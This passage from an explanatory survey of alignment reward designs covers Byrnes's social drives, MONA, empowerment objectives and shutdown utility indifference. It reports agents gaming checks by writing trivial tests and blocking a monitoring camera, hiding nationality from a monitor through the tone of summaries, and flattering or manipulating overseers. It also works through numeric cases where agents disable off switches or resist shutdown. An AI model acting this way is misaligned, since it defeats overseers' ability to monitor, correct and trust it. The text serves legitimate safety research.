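An agent that feels bad when it thinks about suffering has a reason not to think about it. Byrnes lists five ways people escape Sympathy Reward. They can ignore the sufferer, pay attention without seeing a person (for instance, by concentrating on a deformity instead of the face), come to see the sufferer as an enemy, come to see the sufferer as unimportant, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine. None of these changes the reward function or blocks the eyes. Similarly, an agent with this drive would not need to cover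 its camera if it could get the same result by thinking about something else.

Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever do look at a suffering friend. He explains this partly by anxiety, which holds their attention against their will, and partly by their liking to think of themselves as compassionate, which is an effect of Approval Reward.

### Forced bliss and pride

An agent driven only by sympathy would be dangerous even if its attention never wavered. Its goal would be to give people more pleasure and less displeasure, with or without their consent. *Social drives 1* points to traces of this goal in human behaviour, such as the lobotomies doctors once gave unhappy patients. If a magic antidepressant existed, sympathy would give people some reason to slip it into an unhappy friend's drink. A powerful agent with no other motive would have reason to put everybody on a heroin drip,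 an outcome Byrnes also feared from LeCun's social drives. It would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because people would then feel less pleasure.

Byrnes attributes most people's unwillingness to drug a friend to Approval Reward. Its strongest effects come from other people's real reactions, but the upstream predictor also responds to imagined ones. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans gets a small reward from picturing how she would look to them in a pair. Byrnes thinks that people do this constantly, perhaps 10,000 times a day, and that they call the result pride. Over the years, these rewards shape which desires people regard as their own and which they regard as mere urges. For example, someone whose friends admire walkers and despise readers may come to describe an evening with a book as a lapse.

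Pride could deter lies that a behaviourist reward would not. In the vase example, the safe lie carries an average penalty of 1 and the truth a penalty of 5. If the robot received a further penalty of 6 for thinking of itself as a liar, the safe lie's total would be 7 and the robot would tell the truth. The extra penalty does not depend on the chance of discovery, so it would deter even a lie that nobody could uncover.

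Wanting to look good to an imagined audience also gives the agent less reason to manipulate people. An agent that wants real people to admire it could try to brainwash them. But people can also care how they would appear to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and a cartoon character can't be brainwashed. Byrnes calls such desires non-consequentialist, because they concern how the agent acts and not what the world is like afterwards. He argues that mixing them with desires about outcomes can prevent the usual instrumental incentives from dominating.

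### When to stop updating an agent's motives

An agent with these rewards would still have a critic that learns from whatever reward it receives. Byrnes describes this learning as sculpting the agent's desires, and he sees dangers in both too much and too little of it.

*Over-sculpting* makes an agent's desires fit the reward function so closely that they also fit its mistakes. If people's feedback is part of the reward, a thoroughly sculpted agent may kidnap their families to get good feedback. Designers could stop updating its desires before it finds such mistakes, while letting it continue to learn facts about the world. But this *under-sculpting* leaves the agent with whatever desires it had at that moment, which may depend on the order of its experiences. The agent must also extend those desires to situations that nobody has scored. A robot whose desires froze when it knew only living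 people would have to decide for itself whether to care about a digital copy of its owner's late grandmother.

Byrnes considers several ways to limit the updates. For example, designers could search the agent's world model for a concept such as human flourishing, make the agent desire it very strongly, and prevent later training from weakening that desire. He proposed a version of this plan in 2023 but has since grown more pessimistic about it.

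The agent could also protect its own desires, as Byrnes does when he avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. Somebody who has spent years working for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. This is good for the designers if the agent's desires are good, but if they are bad, it is the resistance to correction that Soares and colleagues described. Byrnes thinks this resistance is a very strong default but not inevitable, because people often welcome the way their desires change as they grow older.

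A third option is to stop the updates only in certain situations, which is how Byrnes thinks human compassion works. He imagines an all-powerful being, Omega, who offers him a series of secret bargains. On the first day, pressing a button puts a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and saves 100,000 people from HIV, so he presses it. By the tenth day, pressing the button would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea, so he refuses. An agent with a behaviourist reward would have learned from the earlier bargains that pressing the button brings reward, but Byrnes feels bad as soon as he thinks about the aliens. His person-detector learned from people who were present, and it did not unlearn compassion when the victims were out of sight.

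He has since withdrawn part of this explanation. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), he writes that he had wrongly linked limited updating with kindness. The difference in the Omega story comes from the reward depending on the right thing, his belief about whether the aliens are happy. Limited updating on its own produces phobias and risk aversion.

The notes also present the problem as a dilemma. If the labels for good and bad keep updating the agent's reactions, new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels are wrong and the agent can exploit them. If the updates stop, the agent's concepts will continue to change until its old reactions lose their original meaning, as happens to a frozen cost when the representation under it drifts. Byrnes leans towards continuing the updates, because people face the same problem, and hopes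 the agent would use foresight to preserve the values it finds important. This could make the agent less corrigible, since an agent able to preserve its values against drift might also preserve them against its designers' attempts to change them.

### What could go wrong in a powerful agent

In the July notes, Byrnes considers what code he would recommend if somebody had already built a brain-like AGI that was indifferent to human welfare and other groups were at most a year or two behind. He examines three ways that copying the two social rewards could fail.

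The agent might care about the wrong set of beings. People's inborn detectors reliably pick out family members and ignore bacteria, but people vary widely in how they respond to beings in between, and some care about flies. An agent could be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or it could spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would tune the agent's detectors to people, with animals benefiting indirectly because people generally want them treated well. This tuning determines which beings the agent cares about at first, but its motives can change that later, as the five escapes from sympathy show.

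Good conduct might also depend on a rough balance of power, and Byrnes argues both sides in a dialogue. On one side, when he is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. A vastly more capable agent could make plans in which it couldn't imagine getting caught, so nothing would hold it back. On the other side, he hardly minds annoying people by publicly disagreeing with them when he is confident he is right, which suggests he cares more about being honest than about what others think of him. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and in Byrnes's view stayed fairly sane and humble. Neither example involves a power imbalance close to the one between people and a superintelligence. Byrnes concludes that some virtues could survive such an imbalance, but only if the designers set up the agent's motives in a particular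 way.

The remaining danger is that an agent's desire for an outcome gradually weakens its virtues. An agent that wanted universal bliss and also respected social norms could shift the norms until they allowed forcing bliss on people. Byrnes replies that an agent with foresight would notice the pattern and disapprove of it. He adds that very strong sympathy leads to forced bliss and very weak sympathy has no effect, so some strength in between should be safe and still useful.

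That last argument holds only while the agent's options stay the same. Suppose sympathy has strength w, ordinary help is worth 2w − 1, where 1 is the effort, and forcing bliss on somebody is worth 100w − 60, where 60 is the damage to the agent's pride. The agent helps when w is above 0.5 and prefers force when w is above about 0.6, so a strength of 0.55 is safe. If a new drug doubles the bliss, force is worth 200w − 60, and the agent prefers it to ordinary help whenever w is above about 0.3. Since the agent still needs a w above 0.5 to help at all, no strength makes it help people without forcing bliss on them. The designers would need to make the pride term grow with the agent's power or act as a limit that no amount of bliss can outweigh. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody knows the right setting.

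### An honest agent in place of an obedient one

The notes then cover which virtues an agent should take pride in and how it could acquire them. In Byrnes's example, Bob becomes a proud wine connoisseur. He may do so because people he admires love wine, or he may love wine himself, come to admire others who love it too, and so feel proud of being like them.

Byrnes thinks that learning virtues from admired people is risky for an agent. If designers choose a trustworthy man called Hugh as its role model, every success in training will involve Hugh expressing approval, but not every one will involve honesty. The agent would probably learn to seem honest, because seeming honest predicts Hugh's immediate reaction. This is an indirect form of the problem with behaviourist rewards.

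He prefers the path that starts with the agent's own likes. An agent that hated confusion and loved understanding could come to admire clear and honest thinkers, and so take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. He explains his own scruples about honesty this way, and admits that he may like the idea partly because it is familiar. His case rests mainly on introspection, and he has not worked out how one of his two proposed mechanisms would operate. He also says that nobody would design the whole arrangement without the human example.

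Byrnes tentatively recommends an agent that is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It could read every book and website but not change them, and it would study how to protect the world from dangerous AI and discuss the options with people. Byrnes expects even this plan to fail, but he thinks the other plans he has come up with are worse.

One of those others is an obedient assistant that wants to help people with whatever they are doing. He calls it corrigible, in the sense used by the researcher Paul Christiano. If the assistant wants people's immediate approval, it will flatter them, and if it wants their eventual approval, it has a reason to brainwash them. Even if it takes pride in being helpful as most people understand it, it will still flatter them, because few people find it helpful when somebody keeps insisting that they are wrong. He also doubts that people would happen to ask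 such an assistant for what he considers urgent.

The truth-seeking agent would lack much of what makes an agent steerable and corrigible. People could ask it questions, but it would decide for itself what was true and important. Its honesty might lead it to tell people that it objected to being switched off, which would be useful to know but would not make it accept being switched off. Byrnes recognizes that an agent that cares too much about the future will escape and act on its own conclusions, while one that cares too little will not work on the right problems. He thinks there is a middle ground because some people seem to occupy it. Those people cannot copy themselves or outwit everyone else, so they are limited evidence about an agent that can.

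The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a related proposal at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, saying that developers should give AI systems something like maternal instincts. He argued that a mother and her baby are the only example of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one, but said he did not know how to achieve this technically. Byrnes is trying to find a technical method, although he doubts that love needs its own design because he expects its principles to resemble those behind sympathy and approval. Hinton's comparison relies almost entirely on care. A mother responds to her baby's crying, but she also overrules the baby for its own good and would not let it decide whether she should be replaced. Like Sympathy Reward, maternal care alone would therefore not make the agent respect people's choices or accept correction.

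### What designers would have to build

Byrnes reports no working agent with Sympathy Reward or Approval Reward. The July notes contain ideas for building one, which need three ingredients.

The agent must have concepts for human emotions, and the reward function must be able to find them among millions of unlabelled numbers. Byrnes leans towards letting the agent watch a lot of video and then having programmers search its world model for the concepts and label them. Alternatively, the agent could have emotions of its own and recognise them in others. Either way, he thinks a detailed model of how human emotions work would help, but nobody has one.

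The agent must also use these concepts when it thinks about people. Ordinary face and speech recognition software, together with a small reward for paying attention to people, could serve as the inborn detectors.

Finally, the concepts have to trigger the rewards. Videos could teach the agent sympathy but not approval, because nobody in a video is reacting to it. To learn approval, the agent would have to talk with real people, and the designers could choose whose approval counts.

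Each ingredient depends on conjecture. Byrnes inferred the circuit from general principles and everyday behaviour, and he says nobody has yet identified the groups of neurons that would mark a person as friend or enemy, as far as he knows. An artificial reward can work without copying the brain correctly, but if the hypothesis is wrong, human kindness no longer shows that a reward of this design produces kind agents.

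A commenter on the 2025 post argued that the problem is more general. An imperfect thought-reading reward also teaches the agent to follow rules unless it can get away with breaking them, because the agent can learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. In the vase example, the owner is more likely to discover lies by reading the robot's thoughts as well as looking for broken china, but this also trains the robot to think about lies in ways that the owner's thought-reading misses. Byrnes partly agreed, saying that the argument applies to at least some thought-reading rewards. He admitted that his post did not explain exactly how human social drives avoid the problem.

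Others think agents could be safe without social drives. One commenter proposed that the reward function estimate its own uncertainty and subtract, say, five times that amount from every score. A strange plan with an estimated reward of 50 and an uncertainty of 12 would score −10, and a familiar one with a reward of 20 and an uncertainty of 2 would score 10. The agent could still try new things, but it would first have to find a safe way to learn more about them. This works only if the uncertainty estimates are reliable, and a learned reward function can give a wrong score with a low uncertainty estimate.

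Another commenter, responding to the July notes, argued that a sufficiently risk-averse agent would cooperate whatever its goals, because it would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over. Byrnes replied with a case in which people ask such an agent how to stop a hostile superintelligence. Rebellion has a 50% chance of success and, if it succeeds, leaves the agent in charge. Honest advice works with probability X and earns the agent $500. Failure brings the same disaster either way, and the agent gains more from successful rebellion, so honest advice can be the better choice only if X is above 50%. Flattering advice that doesn't work would earn the $500 for certain before the disaster. Greater risk aversion makes that option more attractive too. The commenter answered that people could raise X by letting the agent carry out its plans without their approval. Byrnes objected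 that an agent with that much freedom could take what it wanted without rebelling.

A reader of the 2025 post suggested a smaller test of Byrnes's ideas, in which researchers would train simple agents in settings that contain information they are not supposed to use, such as the tests that will grade their code. The researchers could then vary how strongly the reward penalises thoughts that go with misbehaviour, and measure how quickly the agents learn to cheat anyway. Byrnes himself plans to study human personality next, specifically how differences in the strength of inborn drives lead some people to seek the truth and others to say what their listeners want to hear.

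## Rewards for human approval and human power

Other designers define an agent's reward directly in terms of the people in charge of it. Some reward the agent for actions that an overseer approves of. Others reward it for leaving people able to achieve many different things.

### Actions an overseer would approve of

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent does not aim at any particular state of the world. In each situation s it estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action a, and it takes the action with the highest estimate:

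action = argmaxₐ Rating(s, a)

Suppose the owner of a tidying robot reaches for the off switch. She would give the robot 9 for standing still, 4 for picking up another toy and 0 for rolling out of reach. A robot that minimises the number of toys on the floor rolls away, but an approval-directed robot stands still. The approval-directed robot is also steerable, because her ratings change when she wants something else.

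The ratings are hypothetical, so the overseer does not have to watch every action. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano calls the agent Arthur and the overseer Hugh. Arthur might make billions of small decisions each second, each based on the rating Hugh would give after thinking about it in depth. Hugh could also have powerful computers, many assistants, the benefit of hindsight and a very long time. The combined system could therefore be much smarter than Hugh. Arthur could advise Hugh on how to oversee it, or oversee a more capable successor itself. Christiano expects this approach would capture the benefits of a goal-directed agent in most situations.

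No real person can give billions of careful ratings a second, so a working agent needs a learned substitute or a way to manage with far fewer ratings.

### Training on one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps.

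Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow it. MONA works like this:

1. The agent takes an action a in state s.
2. The environment returns an immediate reward r_I(s, a).
3. The overseer forecasts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. This forecast is the approval r_A(s, a).
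4. Training strengthens or weakens the action according to r_I + r_A alone. Later rewards have no effect on it.

Suppose a robot can earn 10 points by moving a lamp in front of a monitoring camera and then pushing the toys under the sofa. If it fetches the basket and tidies properly, it earns only 6, because it misses a few toys. Neither first step earns any points itself. Ordinary training favours moving the lamp, because that leads to the higher total. Under MONA, the owner scores each first step by how useful she expects it to be. She gives fetching the basket 5 points and moving the lamp 1, because she thinks better light might help a little. Training then favours the basket, even though she has not noticed the trick.

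This is close to the planning formula in which an agent adds up the cost of the steps it can foresee and a critic estimates the rest. Under MONA, the overseer makes that estimate. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version that optimises several steps of reward and adds the overseer's forecast at the end. This version gets closer to ordinary training as it covers more steps.

A proof using a causal influence diagram shows that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to control only the present state and rewards, while an ordinary agent also has an incentive to control all later ones. The proof concerns the incentives that training creates and does not guarantee that the agent will never hack its reward. An agent may block the camera by accident and then find that hiding the toys earns a reward immediately, or it may have acquired its motives before this training began.

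### Three tests of MONA

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to make the tests trivial. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at such problems to improve.

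The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. In the data, nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

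The MONA agent scored about that much. The ordinary agent scored more, although its monitor penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For an applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the finances favourably if she was Welsh and critically if she was English. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change.

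The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is closest to sensor tampering. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. There are two boxes, but the designers want only one in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. An honest route of 5 steps would earn 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, while a 15-step route that blocks the camera would earn 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera.

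Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from the data that the original team released for its neural-network agents:

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Puts in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the habit about as quickly as a new agent learned the task, so the result does not depend on the agent failing to discover the trick.

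However, the approval in this test was unusually good, because the researchers computed it from a policy that already solved the task as intended. When they added noise to the approval, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, it performed well without hacking at some horizons, but it hacked again when the horizon was too long. If blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could optimise over a longer horizon without hacking.

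The camera belongs to the monitor, and blocking it increases reward only several steps later. If a robot's cost is computed from its own camera image, however, taping a photograph over the lens can lower that cost at the next step. MONA keeps the immediate reward, so it does not remove this incentive. To counter it, the overseer would have to disapprove of the tape strongly enough to outweigh the gain, or the designers would have to leave out the camera-based cost.

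### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA learns only strategies whose steps look useful to the overseer, so it misses good strategies that she does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move that the program AlphaGo played in the second game of its winning match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would have made it difficult or impossible to learn.

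If the overseer had perfect foresight, MONA would in theory find the best possible policy. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can outperform the expert, but it will usually earn less measured reward than an ordinarily trained agent. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, for which they prefer better monitoring. They intend it for systems whose plans people can no longer check.

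A more serious difficulty is that an easy way to improve the forecasts brings back the hacking. In the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with an actual result by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model and using the reward for its decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality in its decisions.

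Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest way is for the overseer to ask whether the action would help her finish the task herself, but this limits the agent to plans she could carry out. She can allow more plans by predicting how useful the action will be if the agent continues. She could also consult a prediction market, but traders might spot the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward, so that she would approve the trick without knowing about it. If she waits for the real outcome and bases her approval on it, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

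Heath tested whether a learned overseer could supply the approval in Camera Dropbox. He trained one network to predict the intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference as approval. The best run produced no hacking, but the agent completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely gets anything done has few chances to hack. Training also lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath's overseer also learns from examples of hacking, so it loses some of MONA's main advantage, that nobody has to recognise the hack.

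### Winning approval by persuasion

Under MONA, the agent still has an incentive to influence how its current action is rated. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could mislead a human rater about what the action will achieve. They suggest letting agents explain their actions before the overseer rates them, but note that this can make single-step hacking more likely. For example, if a robot gets 5 points for fetching the basket and 8 for moving the lamp with a clever explanation, training favours moving the lamp. MONA also cannot stop a chatbot from flattering its user, because flattery can earn a good rating in a single reply.

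Steven Byrnes, who worked out the reward based on human pride, examines a possible answer in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). IDA (Iterated Distillation and Amplification) is the family of algorithms that Christiano hoped would produce approval-directed agents. Byrnes doubts that these algorithms would work very well, but thinks the underlying idea may be worth saving.

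He takes an analogy from the researcher Abram Demski. Just as judging plans by the present reward function removes an agent's incentive to edit that function, judging them by a person's present opinion could remove its incentive to manipulate her. An agent that maximises her future rating has a reason to deceive or brainwash her, but if she judges plans before the agent acts, a plan to brainwash her gets a low score.

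For example, suppose the robot considers persuading its owner that hidden toys count as tidied. Afterwards she would rate the result 10, but if she saw the whole plan today, she would rate it 1 and honest tidying 7. An agent that maximises her future rating deceives her, while one that uses her present judgement of the plan tidies the room.

This works only if she judges the deception as well as the clean-looking floor. Byrnes, following Demski, describes two obstacles. A person cannot inspect trillions of plans written in the agent's own learned code, so the agent needs a learned imitation of her, which may rate plans wrongly. She may also be unable to judge a plan that depends on science she has never heard of. Putting her judgement inside the agent's planning can therefore limit what the agent achieves.

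One commenter proposed rewarding the agent for explanations that the imitated person understands. This could help with unfamiliar science, but it would also train the agent to produce explanations that seem convincing. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes points out that experts on AI alignment constantly disagree, so some of them must find incorrect plans convincing. An agent that wanted their approval would not have to give them a correct plan.

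Byrnes thinks human pride shows that the mechanism can exist in a capable mind, because someone planning to trick a friend can imagine the friend disapproving of the plan. Other desires can still outweigh the imagined disapproval. Another commenter objected that nothing corrects the imagined judgement if it departs from what is good. Byrnes offers the analogy as a way to study the problem and says he has no complete plan.

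### Measuring what a person can bring about

An agent could avoid predicting what people approve of and instead keep many options open for them. *Empowerment* measures this as the information-theoretic capacity of a person's actions to affect later states. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. If A is the person's action and S′ is the later state, it is

E = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

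H(S′) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the later state before the action is known, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The maximum is over all the ways the person could distribute her choices among the actions.

Suppose the owner stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. If she is equally likely to choose any of them, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will end up, and knowing her choice removes all of it, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the robot locks three doors and she has to go through the fourth, only one outcome is possible and her empowerment is 0. It is also 0 if all four doors are open but each leads to a random room, because her choice has no effect on where she ends up.

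A robot rewarded for a person's empowerment would unlock doors for her without having to know where she wants to go. Turner and colleagues' theorems about power explain why an agent with some other goal might seek options for itself. The empowerment reward leads the agent to seek options for the person instead.

Empowerment is hard to compute in realistic settings, so an early attempt to use it for assistance, *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du and colleagues, 2020), used a simpler substitute. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes this substitute as the variance of the final states when actions are chosen at random. If four random walks through the house end at positions −3, −1, 1 and 3, the variance is 5, but it falls to 0 if a locked door makes them all end at 0.

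The substitute can count variety as control. For example, random walks on a slippery floor may end in many different places, even though a person on that floor has less choice about where she goes. Heitzig and Potham also cite work from 2024 that approximates empowerment itself from learned representations of states.

### An objective for the power of many people

Heitzig and Potham start from the goals a person might have. For each possible goal g, the agent estimates the probability V(g) that the person would reach it if she tried. Her power W is then

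X = Σ V(g)^ζ, W = log₂ X

where the sum covers all her possible goals. If she can choose among k goals and be certain of reaching the one she chooses, W is log₂ k, so four certain goals again give 2 bits. The exponent ζ is above 1, so the agent prefers reliable options. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives X = 2 and a power of 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results, gives X = 4 × (½)² = 1 and a power of 0.

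The agent needs a model of how people decide, including their habits, social norms, mistakes and expectations of each other, but it does not try to discover a person's actual goal. Heitzig and Potham consider that too uncertain, because people's preferences change and cannot be fully determined from their behaviour.

The model also assumes that people expect the worst from the agent unless it has made a commitment. For example, if a robot might ignore the word "stop", its owner can't rely on it near a hot stove. If it commits to obeying the word, she can count on that when she makes plans, which increases her power. The reward gives the agent a reason to label its controls and follow commands, even though obedience is not part of the reward's definition.

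To combine several people, the agent uses the reward

U = −(Σ X_h^(−ξ))^η

with one term for each person h. The exponent ξ is at least 1, and η is above 1. Suppose that ξ = 1 and η = 2. If two people each have X = 4, they have 2 bits of power each, and U = −(¼ + ¼)² = −0.25. If one has X = 16 and the other has X = 1, they still have 4 bits in total, but U = −(1/16 + 1)² ≈ −1.13. The agent strongly prefers the equal distribution and protects a person's last bit of power most of all. The exponent η also discourages it from taking a lot of power away now in order to provide more later.

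The agent adds up U over time, with less weight on the distant future, and maximises the total only softly. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to (−Q)^(−β), where Q is the action's expected long-term value and β is finite. If β is 2 and the two available actions have Q values of −1 and −2, the agent picks the better one 80% of the time. Heitzig and Potham intend soft maximisation to reduce the risks of optimising an imperfect measure too hard.

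They derive algorithms for computing the measure in small, fully known worlds and for learning it by trial and error, and work out how an agent would behave in various simple situations. They conclude cautiously that such an objective might be safer than a direct goal. The examples assume that the agent already has a good world model, so they do not show that a robot could learn to measure a real family's power.

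*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops the same framework. It combines a person's ability to reach each goal into a measure of that person's power, then combines those measures across people, time and possible futures. Designers have to decide how to trade gains against losses at each step.

### What happens to the off switch

An agent that values human power has a reason to keep its off switch working, because switching the agent off is one of the things people might want to do. But it may predict that people will have less power without its help. Heitzig and Potham conclude that their agent would generally accept correction but might sometimes refuse to let people destroy or even pause it.

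A simplified two-day example shows how both can follow from the same reward. While the robot is running, its owner can reach any of eight goals with certainty, and she is equally likely to want each. One goal is to have the robot off tomorrow. If the robot disables its switch, she has seven goals left on both days. The daily loss is 1/X, which corresponds to ξ = η = 1. Heitzig and Potham require a larger η, but η = 2 gives the same ranking.

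| What the robot does | Loss today | Expected loss tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone, and she can reach 4 goals without the robot | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.266 |
| Leaves the switch alone, and she can reach 2 goals without the robot | 0.125 | 0.172 | 0.297 |
| Disables the switch | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.286 |

The robot does better to leave its off switch alone if the human can reach four goals without its help, but to disable the switch if she can reach only two. The more she depends on the robot, the more reason it has to resist being switched off. A carer robot for someone who can't get out of bed would have a particularly strong reason.

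### Whose power, and to do what

A robot that maximises one person's empowerment may reduce another's. If it gives its owner control of every lock in a shared house, she gains options and her flatmate loses them. A reward that combines both people's power can prevent this. Suppose the owner's X would rise from 8 to 16 and the flatmate's would fall from 4 to 2. With ξ = 1, the sum inside U would rise from 1/8 + 1/4 = 0.375 to 1/16 + 1/2 = 0.5625. A larger sum means a lower reward, so the robot would not give the owner control of the locks.

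But the same rule can make the robot take power from its owner. If she has X = 64 and the flatmate has X = 2, the sum is about 0.516. Reducing her X to 8 and raising the flatmate's to 4 lowers the sum to 0.375, so the robot prefers the change, although she loses 3 bits and the flatmate gains only 1. Heitzig and Potham recognise that their agent may redistribute power between people. Some people would welcome that, but it makes the robot less steerable for an owner who objects.

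The measure also depends on which goals the agent counts. Suppose the owner can visit two places outside the house or watch four television channels, and the agent counts each as one goal. She has log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits of power. If the agent locks the front door and installs a system with 60 channels, she has log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits. The agent rates the locked house higher because its list of goals divides television more finely than the outside world.

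Heitzig and Potham want to derive the list of goals from learned representations of the world and from the general human goals that language models encode. They define a goal as a set of states, because single-state goals would be too specific and would behave badly whenever the world model became more detailed. Deriving the list this way removes the need for data on each person's goals, but somebody still has to decide which differences between states matter. A learned list could also change meaning when the representation changes, as LeCun's frozen cost terms could.

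### Byrnes's objection to the idea of empowerment

Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that the problem goes beyond choosing the right list. People usually think of empowerment as the ability of someone's free will to get what it wants, and of manipulation as making a person's action come from somebody else's will. Both ideas treat a person's deepest wishes as uncaused. But wishes have causes, including hunger, upbringing and conversations, and a capable agent can influence many of them.

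Byrnes therefore expects the ideas to become less coherent as an agent gets better at predicting people. If a robot can predict how each possible sentence will change its owner's wishes, it can't avoid influencing them just by choosing its words carefully. It needs a way to tell good advice from manipulation, and Byrnes has not found one that he could build into a brain-like AGI.

Byrnes considers several candidates. An agent could avoid changing a person's wishes from what they would have been had it done nothing, but even a true fact can change what someone wants. It could move people only towards conclusions they would reach after unlimited reflection, but he doesn't know how to train an agent to want that, or whether such reflection has a definite result. It could provide information without caring what people end up wanting. He thinks such an agent would explain difficult ideas badly,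 because a good teacher has to care whether the student understands.

Agents could also learn which kinds of influence people consider acceptable. This again relies on human approval, and it raises Byrnes's worry that an agent with strong goals of its own would gradually shift people's norms. People already call the same influence "inspiration" or "manipulation" depending on whether they like it.

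One commenter argued that a useful definition of non-manipulation should exist. The commenter reasoned that a general intelligence breaks problems into smaller ones, and that the parts working on those must not overwrite each other's goals, so any working mind would contain some form of non-manipulation. Byrnes replied that the human brain does not consist of such separate parts and keeps its wider goal in the background while it works on a detail. The commenter pointed out that people often lose sight of their wider goals. Even if the commenter's argument is right, researchers would still need to find the definition and a way to make an agent apply it to people.

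Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids some of this objection because it has an exact formula that does not mention free will. But it measures a person's ability to achieve each goal she might have, whichever goal she actually has. If the robot talks her out of ever wanting to switch it off, her measured power stays the same because she could still switch it off if she wanted to.

In the two-day example, successful persuasion would leave her with eight goals on both days, for a total loss of 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25. That is lower than the loss from either disabling the switch or leaving both the switch and her wishes alone. If the robot's world model can predict the effect of the conversation, the reward favours persuading her, even when she could manage fairly well without the robot.

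## Making the agent neutral about being shut down

An agent rewarded for how much power people have protects its off switch only while the switch adds to that power. Designers could instead choose an objective under which the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing its own shutdown.

Soares and colleagues think it would be a mistake to penalise tampering with the shutdown button instead, because the agent would still have a reason to look for ways around the penalty. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

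### Five conditions for a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues study a model with three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written two utility functions (rewards, in the terms used so far). U_N describes the normal task and may contain mistakes, while U_S rewards shutting down. The programmers want to combine them into a single function U that meets five conditions:

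1. If the programmers press the button, U favours shutting down.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself, or to make somebody else press it.
4. U favours building helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects, the agent maximises U_N.

A solution would also help people change an agent's goals, not just switch it off. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference* describes the general problem as building a switch that moves an agent from one utility function to another. With such a switch, the owner of a tidying robot could replace a bad definition of "toy" without the robot resisting.

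### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Take a robot for which normal operation is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 2. Its owner will press the button with probability 0.5, and disabling the button costs the robot 1. Without any correction, the robot disables the button. If the designers add 8 to the value of shutdown, it leaves the button alone:

| | Leave the button alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
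| No correction | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Bonus of 8 for shutdown | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (2 + 8) = 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

This is *utility indifference*, a technique that Stuart Armstrong, one of Soares's co-authors, introduced. For a first action a, the bonus is

B(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

where E stands for an expected value. The first term pays the agent what it would have expected to earn if nobody had pressed the button. The second takes away what it expects to earn by shutting down. If p is the probability of a press, the agent's total expected utility is

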